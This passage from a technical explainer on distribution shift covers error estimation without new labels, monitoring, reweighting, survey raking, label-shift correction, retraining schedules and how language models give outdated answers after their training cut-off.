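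The nuisance-call filter can show how this helps. Suppose its operator also records whether each call lasts less than a minute, as 80% of nuisance calls from mobiles and 20% of wanted ones do. At first, nuisance calls make up 30% of mobile calls, so 38% of mobile calls are short. Later, 62% are short. If q is the new nuisance share among mobile calls, then

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.62

and q is 70%. The operator has found the new nuisance share without labelling a single new call.

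This works only because nuisance and wanted calls differ in length. If half of each kind were short, the share of short calls would be half whatever the value of q. The calculation also assumes that wanted calls have not become shorter. If people had started sending long messages instead of making long calls, the method would count some of that change as an increase in nuisance calls.

Chen and colleagues generalise this in a method called SEES, which weights the old cases so that their inputs resemble the new ones. Each weight depends only on the case's outcome and a small set of inputs that the method selects. The weighted average error on the old labelled cases is the estimate of the model's error on the new data. The selected inputs also suggest what has changed.

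Researchers tested SEES on COVID-19 test data after raising the positive rate from 40% to 80% among older people and from 40% to 50% among younger ones. The true gap in accuracy between the old and new data was 15.5 percentage points, and SEES estimated 16.7. A method that assumes label shift (BBSE) estimated 26.3, and one that assumes covariate shift (KLIEP) estimated 1.6. The researchers had designed the change to fit sparse joint shift, so the test favoured SEES.

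Real differences between US states and between years are a harder test. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, in the accuracy gap estimated by two versions of SEES.

| Data | SEES, continuous | SEES, discrete | BBSE | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, between states | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, between states | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, between years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

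The continuous version of SEES had the smallest error in every comparison, but the discrete version was slightly worse than BBSE on the insurance data. In simulations, SEES was also slightly worse than BBSE when only the outcomes had shifted. Its estimates generally became less accurate as more inputs changed.

Researchers continue to improve estimates that use no new labels. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports 30–70% better performance than earlier methods, especially on the shifts that harmed the model most. Since no such method can work for every shift, these gains may not hold for a change unlike those tested.

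### Correcting predicted labels with a few true ones

A small number of new labels can replace an assumption about how the data have changed. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many predicted ones. A second model, or the deployed model itself, predicts the missing labels. The predicted error is the error the deployed model would have if those labels were right. Its estimate is then corrected as follows:

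corrected error = predicted error on unlabelled cases + (true error on labelled cases − predicted error on labelled cases)

In an invented example, a company checks its nuisance-call filter. The predicted error is 8% on 10,000 unlabelled calls. Staff also listen to 200 other calls and label them. On these calls, the predicted error is 7% and the true error is 12%. The predicted labels have therefore missed 5 percentage points of error, and the corrected estimate is

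8% + (12% − 7%) = 13%

The 200 labelled calls alone would give an estimate of 12%, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. These calls contain 24 true errors, while the predicted labels show 14. If all 14 are among the 24, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.6 points. If none are, the standard error rises to 3.1 points, and the company would have done better to ignore the predicted labels.

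Zhang and colleagues guard against this by multiplying both predicted errors by a factor η, which they estimate from earlier data. The factor is large when predicted and true errors tend to occur on the same cases. When the two are unrelated, it falls towards zero, leaving only the true error on the labelled cases.

The method does not require accurate predictions, but the labelled cases must be a random sample of the current ones. If half of the company's calls now come from mobile phones but staff label only landline calls, the sample does not meet this requirement.

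| Invented example | Predicted error | True error | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landline calls | 7% | 12% | 5 points |
| Mobile calls | 9% | 24% | 15 points |
| All calls | 8% | 18% | 10 points |

The company would apply the landline correction to every call and estimate an error of 13% instead of 18%. This is coverage bias again, because half the calls are missing from the labelled sample. Their correction differs from the landline one by 10 points, so the overall estimate is 5 points too low.

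For continuous monitoring, Zhang and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the model's average error since monitoring began. They raise an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. As with a betting test, the user sets the maximum probability of ever raising a false alarm.

In the main experiments, each step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The researchers compared their method with a monitor that used only the labelled cases.

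| Task | Step at which error passed the tolerance | Alarm with corrected predictions | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy photos | 600 | about 760 | about 800 |
| Language model answering harder questions | 280 | about 500 | about 530 |

Using the predicted labels shortened the delay by about a fifth on the photos and an eighth on the questions. A monitor with no new labels never detected the change in the photos. More accurate predicted labels helped. When the much stronger model GPT-4.1 supplied them for the language task, the alarm came around step 450.

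These experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, much more than the usual 5%, and a stricter limit would have made the delays longer. In a separate test on the language task, the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout.

As with DDM, a long period of low error can delay the alarm. If the error is 10% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 20%, the average over all steps takes another 1,000 steps to reach 15%. A company with a tolerance of 5 percentage points would get no alarm before then, except by chance.

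### A changed population or a broken pipeline

A model can also fail because of a fault in the pipeline, the software that prepares its inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If its records show a drop in listening, users may really be listening less, in which case more of them are likely to leave. But the pipeline may instead have failed to match users with their listening records and filled in zeros. Those users are still listening, and their risk of leaving has not changed.

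The researchers simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that balances missed departures against false predictions of departure. One method, importance weighting, assumes the drop comes from a change in the population, so it gives more weight to the kinds of old cases that have become more common. Another, optimal transport, assumes the recorded inputs changed but the outcomes did not, so it pairs new cases with old ones and uses the old cases' outcomes. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

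| What really changed | Assume the score has not changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed for half of users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

A method that assumed the wrong cause did worse than simply assuming no change. When both causes were present, neither method was reliable.

Counterfactual model testing reproduces both a data fault and a population shift on old labelled data. If matching now fails for half of users, engineers remove the affected fields from a random half of the old cases and fill them in as the faulty pipeline would. They then weight the old cases to reflect the current population, using only columns that the fault did not affect. Finally, they run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

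Reproducing the fault in the old records also shows how much a repair would help. In an invented example, a model gets 20% of young customers and 10% of older ones wrong without the fault, and 25% and 20% wrong with it. If 80% of current customers are young, the estimated error is 24% with the fault and 18% without it, so a repair would cut the error by 6 percentage points. On the old records, in which half the customers were young, the same repair would have appeared to cut it by 7.5 points.

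The researchers tested the method on 12 public datasets from the TableShift collection, and on data about subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. The population differences were real, but the researchers introduced the faults themselves. The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault caused missing data.

| Estimate | TableShift | Subscriptions | Loans |
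|---|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy has not changed | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Reproduce the population change only | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Reproduce the fault only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Reproduce both | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both the population change and the fault gave the best estimates here, though by a very small margin for loans. But for the F1 score on loans, assuming no change was more accurate. Estimates of the gain from a repair improved in every comparison when the researchers reproduced both changes rather than the fault alone.

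Engineers might use the results to decide which faults to repair first, since large faults are not always the most urgent. In week 6 of a simulated 12-week case with five faults, the pipeline failed to match many users with their profiles, but repairing this would have helped little. A less conspicuous error in how it recorded payment types did the most harm. In week 12, repairing out-of-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score.

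The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users who left nearly doubled. The researchers did not establish the cause. The method assumes that, once it has matched the population on the unaffected columns, those columns still relate to the other inputs and the outcome in the same way. It also needs records of what went wrong in the pipeline. With four simultaneous faults, its estimates became less accurate as the researchers left more of the faults unidentified. Nobody has yet shown how well it works on real incidents.

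In the invented credit example, applicants really did give up their landlines, but this affected the model in the same way as a fault that erased landline numbers at random. If the lender weighted its old records to match the new share of applicants without landlines, it would repeat the old model's mistake and predict a default rate of 25.2%. If it instead recoded 66 of the 90 old applicants with landlines as having none, without changing their outcomes, it would get the correct rate of 12%. The lender cannot tell from the landline field which calculation is right, but it could tell from repayment records for a random sample of recent applicants.

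## Correcting a model or an estimate after a change

The correction has to fit the kind of change. Under covariate shift, weighting old records to match the new inputs gives the right answer without any new outcome data, but the same method would mislead the lender in the invented credit example.

| What changed | Correction | Data to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of inputs (covariate shift) | Weight old cases by their inputs | New inputs |
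| Frequency of outcomes (label shift) | Weight old cases by their outcomes | New inputs |
| Relation of outcome to input (concept shift) | Adjust or retrain the model | New inputs with outcomes |
| The old data lack a whole group | No calculation is enough | Cases from that group, with outcomes |

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the old data show the right outcomes for each input but contain the inputs in the wrong proportions. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed giving each old case an importance weight, the ratio of its probability in the target population to its probability in the data at hand:

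w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

Let the loss be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate. The expected loss in the target population is

E_target[loss] = Σ p_target(x) P(y|x) loss(x,y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by p_source(x) gives

E_target[loss] = Σ p_source(x) P(y|x) w(x) loss(x,y) = E_source[w(x) × loss]

The weighted average over old cases therefore equals the plain average over new ones. This holds only if P(y|x) is the same in both populations.

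In the invented nuisance-call example, covariate shift raised the mobile share of calls from 20% to 80%. Each old mobile call gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each landline call a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A filter that lets every call through is wrong about 10% of landline calls and 30% of mobile ones, so its weighted error is

0.8 × 0.25 × 10% + 0.2 × 4 × 30% = 26%

With many inputs, these probabilities are unknown, but their ratio can be estimated by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the training data has equal numbers of old and new cases, 80 of every 100 mobile calls in it are new, and the odds of 80 to 20 give the weight of 4. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) caution in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that such estimates are not guaranteed to be correct.

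Engineers can also use the weights to train a model, though some models do not need them. A filter that stores a separate estimate for each type of line already has the right figures, 10% and 30%, whatever the mix of calls. A filter with one estimate for all calls would need to change that estimate from 14% to 26%. Tian (2024) gives the general reason in *Lecture 3*. If a model can express the true relation and is fitted by maximum likelihood, the true parameters minimise the expected loss at every input, and therefore for any mix of inputs.

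### The price of survey weights

Pollsters use the same ratio when they weight each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In a hypothetical poll, 900 respondents have landlines and 100 have only a mobile phone, while the population is 60% landline and 40% mobile-only. Each landline respondent gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.667, and each mobile-only respondent gets a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4.

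The weighted sample has the right proportions, but 100 people now determine 40% of the result. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted respondents who would give the same precision:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.667² + 100 × 4²) = 1,000,000 / 2,000 = 500

Weighting has therefore halved the effective sample size. For a result near 50%, the margin of error rises from 3.1 to 4.4 percentage points. The formula assumes that answers vary about as much within one group as within the other.

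The calculation also suggests that money for more interviews would be better spent on mobile-only respondents. Another 100 mobile-only interviews would raise the effective sample size to 833, while another 900 landline interviews would raise it only to 556.

Weighting can make a model or an estimate worse if the bias it removes is smaller than the random error it adds. Suppose mobile-only people make up 10% of a poll's sample but should make up 40%. If their answers to a question differ from everyone else's by 2 points, the unweighted poll is off by only 0.6 points. A pollster might reasonably accept that error, but would need the interviews with mobile-only people to know how small it was.

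### When no weight exists

The table shows what happens if the pollster still interviews 1,000 people but reaches fewer who have only a mobile.

| Invented example: mobile-only respondents | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 500 |
| 10 | 40 | 61 |
| 1 | 400 | 6 |
| 0 | None | – |

With no mobile-only respondents, the weight would be 0.4 divided by zero. Importance weighting requires overlap: every kind of case in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the data. Without overlap, the pollster has to interview some of the missing people.

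Weighting the landline respondents by age would not reliably fill the gap, as Pew's 2010 results for voters under 50 showed.

### Raking on a small table

Pollsters usually need to correct for several characteristics at once. Raking, which the CDC adopted for its health survey in 2011, lets them do so with only the population totals for each characteristic.

Suppose 160 of the 1,000 respondents are under 45, while 42% of the population is under 45 and 40% has only a mobile. The pollster first scales the weights of the two phone groups to match their shares of the population, then does the same for the two age groups, and then repeats both steps. Each cell below shows the rounded sum of the weights.

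| Invented example | Under 45, landline | Under 45, mobile only | 45 and over, landline | 45 and over, mobile only | All under 45 | All mobile only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 100 | 60 | 800 | 40 | 160 | 100 |
| Match phone type | 67 | 240 | 533 | 160 | 307 | 400 |
| Match age | 91 | 329 | 446 | 134 | 420 | 463 |
| Match phone type again | 102 | 284 | 498 | 116 | 386 | 400 |
| Match age again | 111 | 309 | 471 | 109 | 420 | 419 |
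| After many rounds | 120 | 300 | 480 | 100 | 420 | 400 |

Each step disturbs the total that the previous step corrected, but by less each time. The final weights for younger respondents are 1.2 with a landline and 5 without one. For older respondents, they are 0.6 with a landline and 2.5 without one. The effective sample size falls to 458.

Raking assumes that the association between the characteristics in the sample is correct. The odds of being under 45 are 12 times as high among mobile-only respondents as among landline respondents, both before and after raking. If the ratio in the population is 5, the four cells will be wrong even though all the totals match.

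The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System stops raking when the weighted shares are close to the population's or after 75 rounds, according to Utah IBIS. Reweighting changes an estimate only if the groups that gain weight answer differently from those that lose it. In one state's landline data, the change to raking raised the share of people with diabetes only from 12.3% to 12.4%, but raised the share reporting fair or poor health from 21.6% to 25.1%.

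### Correcting for label shift with a confusion matrix

Label shift is plausible when the outcome causes the inputs. During a pneumonia outbreak, more people are ill, but the illness looks the same on an X-ray as before. The right weight for an old case is then the new frequency of its outcome divided by the old frequency. Nobody has observed the new frequency, so Lipton and colleagues estimate it from an existing classifier's predictions.

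Suppose a phone company has a better filter that considers calling patterns as well as the type of line. In the old labelled data it flags 80% of nuisance calls and 5% of wanted ones. Under label shift these two rates stay the same, because each kind of call still looks as it did. If the filter now flags 24.5% of all calls, and q is the new share of nuisance calls, then

0.80q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.245

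and q is 26%, up from 14%.

With more than two outcomes, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations. The confusion matrix C records how often each prediction occurred with each true outcome in the old data.

| Invented example, share of old calls | Nuisance | Wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| Not flagged | 2.8% | 81.7% |

If μ lists the share of new cases that receive each prediction, and w lists the weight for each outcome, then

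μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ

Here the weights are 1.86 for nuisance calls and 0.86 for wanted ones. The company can retrain the filter with these weights, or keep the filter and multiply the odds in every estimate by 1.86/0.86, about 2.2. The multiplication turns an estimated risk of 30% into 48% and one of 10% into 19%.

The classifier must flag the two outcomes at different rates, but it does not have to be accurate or well calibrated. If it flags 80% of calls with one outcome and 5% of calls with the other, a 1-point error in the share of flagged calls changes q by 1.3 points. With rates of 20% and 15%, the same error changes q by 20 points. If the rates are equal, C has no inverse and the method fails.

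Chance can also produce an impossible estimate, such as a q of −1.3% if the filter happened to flag only 4% of a batch. Training with a negative weight would reward the model for its mistakes, so Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero. Their method also cannot estimate the new frequency of an outcome if the matrix was built without any examples of it. When future frequencies are unknown, they suggest collecting equal numbers of examples of each outcome for training.

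In simulated label shifts on handwritten digits, their estimates improved faster with more data than those of kernel mean matching. That method compares the inputs themselves and could handle only about 8,000 examples. Correcting when nothing has shifted can damage a good classifier, so they propose correcting only after a test detects a change.

An analyst can partly check the label shift assumption by weighting the old cases and comparing their inputs with those of the new cases. In the nuisance-call example, the weighted old calls would be 23% mobile. If 80% of the new calls are mobile, or if the share is still exactly 20% in a very large sample, something other than label shift has happened.

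### New outcomes after concept shift

Under concept shift, nuisance calls rose from 30% to 90% of mobile calls. Weighting by input gives every old mobile call the same weight, so 30% of the weighted mobile calls are still nuisances. Giving nuisance and wanted calls different weights could produce the correct figure of 90%, but the company would have to know that figure to calculate the weights.

Labelling a random sample of 100 new mobile calls would give an estimated share of about 90%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. A model with dozens of inputs needs many more than 100 outcomes, so when outcomes are scarce, it may be better to change only part of the model.

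In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) built a score from 14 answers in a 2015 survey of American high school students to identify those who reported a suicide attempt in the past year. They then applied it to four later surveys. The score ranked students about equally well throughout, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.86, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four later surveys.

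Each updating method then received between 250 and 4,000 outcomes from the later survey. The simplest method changed only the intercept, the model's constant term, which meant multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor. The label shift correction has the same form, but here the factor comes from observed outcomes. Full refitting re-estimated all the coefficients.

With 250 outcomes, refitting lowered the median AUC by about 0.04, and adjusting the intercept did better in all 50 repetitions. About one student in ten reported an attempt, so there were only about 25 attempts from which to estimate a whole model. Adjusting the intercept met the researchers' standard for accurate risks in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 outcomes, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000.

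The company would need a separate adjustment for mobile calls in its nuisance-call filter, because only mobile calls have changed. Raising all the odds by a single factor large enough to correct the mobile estimate would make the landline estimate wrong.

### How much old data to keep

When a company retrains a model, including older cases reduces random error, but those cases may reflect conditions that no longer hold. Suppose a lender wants to estimate the share of its current applicants who have no landline. The true share is near 50% and rises by a third of a percentage point a month, roughly the average rate of increase in the United States from 2005 to 2023. The lender receives 100 applications a month and estimates the share by averaging over the most recent ones.

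| Invented example: months of data | Error from old data, points | Typical random error, points | Combined, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 24 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 9.8 | 0.6 | 9.9 |

The best window here is eight months. With 1,000 applications a month, random error matters less and the best window shrinks to four months. The best window is also shorter when change is faster.

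Discarding old data when retraining a model sometimes makes little difference to accuracy. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that predict failures of hard drives and computing jobs. It compared keeping all the data with using a sliding window, which drops the oldest period whenever a new one arrives. The window was equally accurate on the hard-drive data and 1 point better on jobs at Alibaba. Keeping everything was up to 1.5 points better on jobs at Google, whose records covered only 29 days. The window reduced energy use by up to 25%.

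Engineers often keep the newest data out of training and use them as validation cases, to choose between versions of a model. The chosen version has then learned only from older cases. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that models did better on later data when the newest cases went into training, even if that meant choosing the validation cases at random. Validation cases can come from earlier periods, but a final test still needs data from after the training period.

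Further training on new data alone can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model becomes worse at its earlier task. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts deaths in seven Toronto hospitals. Training it further on growing amounts of data from community hospitals steadily reduced its accuracy at academic ones. Forgetting does no harm if the old conditions have disappeared. But as long as some callers still use landlines, a speech recogniser needs both landline and mobile speech in its training data, as in the mixed training that engineers used around 2000.

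### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

An organisation can retrain a model at fixed intervals or wait until a drift detector signals a change. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared these policies in 3,933 simulated runs. Most runs used artificial streams of 10,000 cases in which the relationship between input and outcome began to change halfway through. Each policy could retrain the model 5, 10 or 20 times. The table shows the accuracy, after the change began, of models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

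| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when recent error passes a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when ADWIN detects a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Errors often crossed the threshold policy's limit by chance, and between 66% and 77% of its retrainings took place before the change. ADWIN retrained too rarely under gradual change, using only 30% of its allowance, because errors rose too slowly to trigger it. The threshold policy's lead under recurring change was small enough to be due to chance.

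The design favoured the schedule somewhat. False alarms are very harmful when retraining is strictly limited, and because the change came at the halfway point, about half of the scheduled retrainings were certain to follow it. The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on real records of network intrusions and loans, but Dasari had added artificial changes to those records too.

Retraining also takes time. If 520 cases arrive while a new model is being trained and deployed, and retraining is scheduled every 500 cases, every other retraining has to be skipped. But after a sudden change, slow deployment raised the threshold policy's accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7% because it kept the policy from using up its allowance too early.

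These choices made little difference when the model learned a little from every new case. Accuracy stayed within about 1 point of what it was with no full retraining. This finding comes from a simple linear model that received each outcome immediately. A lender that waits three years for repayment data cannot update its model this way.

Results from real deployments and records are mixed. Subasri and colleagues found that updating the hospital model after a detected shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) reports that retraining after alarms made malware classifiers much more accurate than never retraining them, but slightly less accurate than retraining them on a schedule.

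When a model is retrained only after a detector finds a change in the data, much of the effect on accuracy and energy use depends on the detector. In experiments by Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues, the best detector for Alibaba's data cut energy use by about 40% compared with weekly retraining and preserved accuracy. Another detector found no change in the same data, which left the model at least 4 points less accurate than with the other retraining methods. On Google's data, two detectors raised alarms so often that they used more energy than daily retraining.

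A detector also takes no account of what retraining costs. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, express that cost as a ratio:

α = cost of retraining / (cost of one error × predictions per period)

Suppose retraining costs $20,000, an error costs $50, and the model makes 10,000 predictions a month. Then α is 0.04. Retraining saves money only if the monthly reductions in the error rate add up to more than 4 percentage points, for example a 1-point reduction that lasts more than four months.

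Regol and colleagues use past results to forecast how accurate the current model and a retrained one would be, then choose whichever has the lower expected cost after allowing for uncertainty. Their method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets. On electricity prices, it retrained the model 2.5 times on average when α was 0.1 and only 0.1 times when α was 0.9. ADWIN, at its stricter setting, retrained once on average at both values.

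Some models need little or no updating. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* reports that, where resistance rates were fairly stable, the original model performed about as well a year later as a fully retrained one and an incrementally updated one. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a model of kidney injury after a heart procedure, for which a monitoring system triggered one full retraining and two smaller adjustments in six years. These updates kept the predicted risks well calibrated, while the original model came to overestimate them.

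### Can adaptation methods do better than recent data?

Even a newly retrained model reflects the recent past, so some researchers try to anticipate change by learning how a model's parameters have shifted over time and projecting that pattern forward. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) tested methods that interpolate or extrapolate parameters on several datasets, without access to future data. None was consistently better than using the most recent model.

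*Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a new method, LoTiC. On four real-world benchmarks, LoTiC ranked first in nine of ten settings against methods including training on only the latest period and continual further training. Its advantage was largest on an artificial task in which two groups of points rotate over time. With one small language model, LoTiC had an error of 0.6% on this task, compared with 12.7% for training on the latest period. Regular rotation is an ideal case for extrapolation, so this gap is weak evidence of how LoTiC would perform on less orderly changes.

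Smaller adjustments may also help. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) adds a weighting step to existing methods. In a test on American yearbook portraits, with models trained on those from before 1970 and tested on later ones, the step improved accuracy for most methods and made little difference for two. Cai and Ye gave models an explicit representation of time, including trends and seasonal cycles, and found a further gain after they had corrected the choice of training data.

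Most of the positive results come from papers that introduce a method, whereas no method was best overall in the test of existing ones. Retraining on recent data is therefore a sensible baseline, and a more elaborate method is worth adopting only if it does better on a company's own later data.

*Temporal Generalization* concludes that progress depends on stating how the data-generating process is expected to change. The decline of landlines shows why. A straight line through the shares of American adults in wireless-only homes in late 2005 and late 2009 would have predicted 75.8% for late 2023, and the actual figure was 76.0%. But the line passes 100% in 2030, so it must fail at some point. And an engineer could not have used trends in landline recordings to predict what the first digital mobile codecs would sound like.

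### Running the old and new systems side by side

Any correction creates a break of its own, because results from before and after it come from different systems. If the old system keeps running for a while, an analyst can separate the effect of the new method from a real change:

new result now − old result before = (new result now − old result now) + (old result now − old result before)

Suppose a survey's old method put smoking at 20% last year, and its new method puts it at 22% this year. If the survey also repeats the old method this year and gets 19%, then the new method added 3 points, and smoking measured by the old method fell by 1 point. Without the repeated measurement, smoking would appear to have increased. The CDC's parallel versions of its health data allowed this kind of comparison before the 2011 switch.

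Comparing two methods requires a large sample. With 1,000 separate respondents for each method, a 3-point difference between estimates near 20% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 each, the standard error is 0.6 points. Applying two sets of weights to the same interviews, or two models to the same cases, usually gives a more precise comparison because much of the random variation is shared.

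Adding the 3 points to every earlier year to make one continuous series would be correct only if the old method's error had been constant. In the invented landline poll, the error grew fivefold as people gave up their landlines, so a correction measured at the end would be far too large for the early years. Running both methods at the same time at several points during the change would show how the error grew.

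A lender that runs two models on the same applications can see where they disagree but not which is right. To find out, it could approve a small random sample of the applicants they disagree on and wait to see who repays. It would probably lose money on some of those loans, but it could use the repayment data to build the next model.

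## Large pretrained models and changes after their training data end

A large language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, books and code written over many years. Its developers do most of this training once, in a stage called pretraining, and the data contain little or nothing from after the training cut-off. Repeating pretraining is very expensive, so developers cannot do it whenever a detector finds drift. Between runs, users who ask about the present get answers based on older text.

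### Old and new facts in the same data

Training text written over many years mixes older and newer descriptions of the world. In a hypothetical example, a school secretary asks a model which phone numbers to record for each family. Older pages would support recording the home number, and recent ones a mobile number for each parent. If the secretary then asks for a program to store the numbers, the model might write one that requires a home number and rejects families who don't have one.

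If the question gives no date, the probability of an answer is roughly an average over the years the text comes from:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(year | question) × P(answer | question, year)

Suppose 900 passages in the training data support the old answer to a question and 100 support the new one. A model that reproduced these proportions would give the old answer 90% of the time. Now suppose the question begins "As of 2025", and that year appears in 1% of the old passages and 40% of the new ones. Only 9 old passages and 40 new ones mention 2025, so the model would give the new answer 82% of the time.

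When a fact changes, the correct answer to an undated question changes too, which is concept shift. If the question includes the date, the relation between question and answer stays the same, but the training data contain no passages for dates after the cut-off. Reweighting cannot supply them, just as it could not help the pollster who reached nobody with only a mobile phone.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted the years mentioned in the training data of OLMo2, an open model with a cut-off of December 2023. The year mentioned most often was 2008 in the main collection and 2010 in a smaller, curated one. These counts show how heavily the text refers to earlier years, but not when it was written, since a page written in 2023 can mention 2008.

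### Accuracy after the cut-off

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) tested older models on 31,510 questions drawn from the news of 2020 to 2024. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by an average of 4.2% per year before its training cut-off and 18.5% per year after it.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 200 questions about financial facts that first became public in each month, such as an interest rate decision. Without searching the web, the models chose from four answers, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37.0% on facts from January 2025 and 27.2% on those from February. Claude Haiku 5.5's scores declined gradually over facts from October 2025 to June 2026. Dai and colleagues saw a similar decline before the cut-offs of several older models, and suggest that the most recent news was still poorly represented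 when developers collected the training data.

Developers' published cut-off dates are therefore only a rough guide. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Li and colleagues found that its accuracy did not fall to its lower level until June. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also warns that a model may contain information from a few months after its stated date. The measured dates are uncertain too. When the researchers resampled the questions for Haiku 4.5, the estimated date ranged from July 2024 to April 2025.

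In a second test, Li and colleagues asked four models to recall the quarterly earnings per share of 50 American companies. They compared each model's answers about results published before its decline began with its answers about results published after the decline ended. They also put the same questions to an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, to check whether the later questions were simply harder.

| Model | Correct, earlier results | Correct, later results | Fall beyond that of the older model, points |
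|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 31.3% | 46.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.7% | 25.3% | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40.3% | 29.7% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.7% | 13.7% | 3.0 |

Only the first two falls are statistically significant. The model that best recalled earlier results had the most room to fall. An investor who tested a Sol-based trading system on those earlier quarters could easily mistake memory for skill, even after removing every later document from the inputs.

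The stored answers to test questions also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) checked the time-sensitive questions in several standard tests and found that between 24% and 64% of the stored answers were wrong by July 2025. A newer model that gives the current answer can be marked wrong.

### Outdated answers when the newer fact is available

Models sometimes give outdated answers even when they contain the newer fact. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) studied Vietnam's administrative reform of 1 July 2025, which changed thousands of facts in one day. The reform reduced the country's 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts and replaced about 10,000 local units, which the researchers call wards, with 3,321. The official tables give the right answer for every old address, and the areas that did not change serve as a control.

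When 67 models were asked which province a ward was in, at least 20 could usually give the new province if the question mentioned the 2025 reform. But when the question gave no hint, 14 of these 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of answers. Adding a date at the start of the question often corrected this, and six models then gave the new province every time.

Some of these answers may be due to the wording, because a question that names an abolished district could be about the old map. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about names of current wards that had existed before the reform, without naming a district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then almost always mentioned the new province. DeepSeek still gave the old province for 82% of the names, so the wording of the question does not explain its errors.

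The position of the date mattered. Many chatbot operators put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. With the date there, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers when they answered without first reasoning in writing. When models reasoned first and the date was in the question itself, seven of eight never gave only the old province.

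The date also made Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 move some unchanged wards to a neighbouring province, which lowered their accuracy on those wards by about 20 points. A company that converts addresses would have to check the ones that should stay the same as well as the ones that should change.

Experiments on smaller models are consistent with this. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of government or chief executive. Among the changes for which a model could produce the newer name, it preferred the older one in 4% to 10% of cases. Adding a date to the question recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of those cases. A model can also repeat a date it has been given while its verb tenses still reflect the old one. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that stating a different year in the prompt changed the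 year a model gave as the current one in 94.6% of trials, but changed the year implied by its verb tenses, such as "was" or "will" after "In 2024 there", in only 1.7%.

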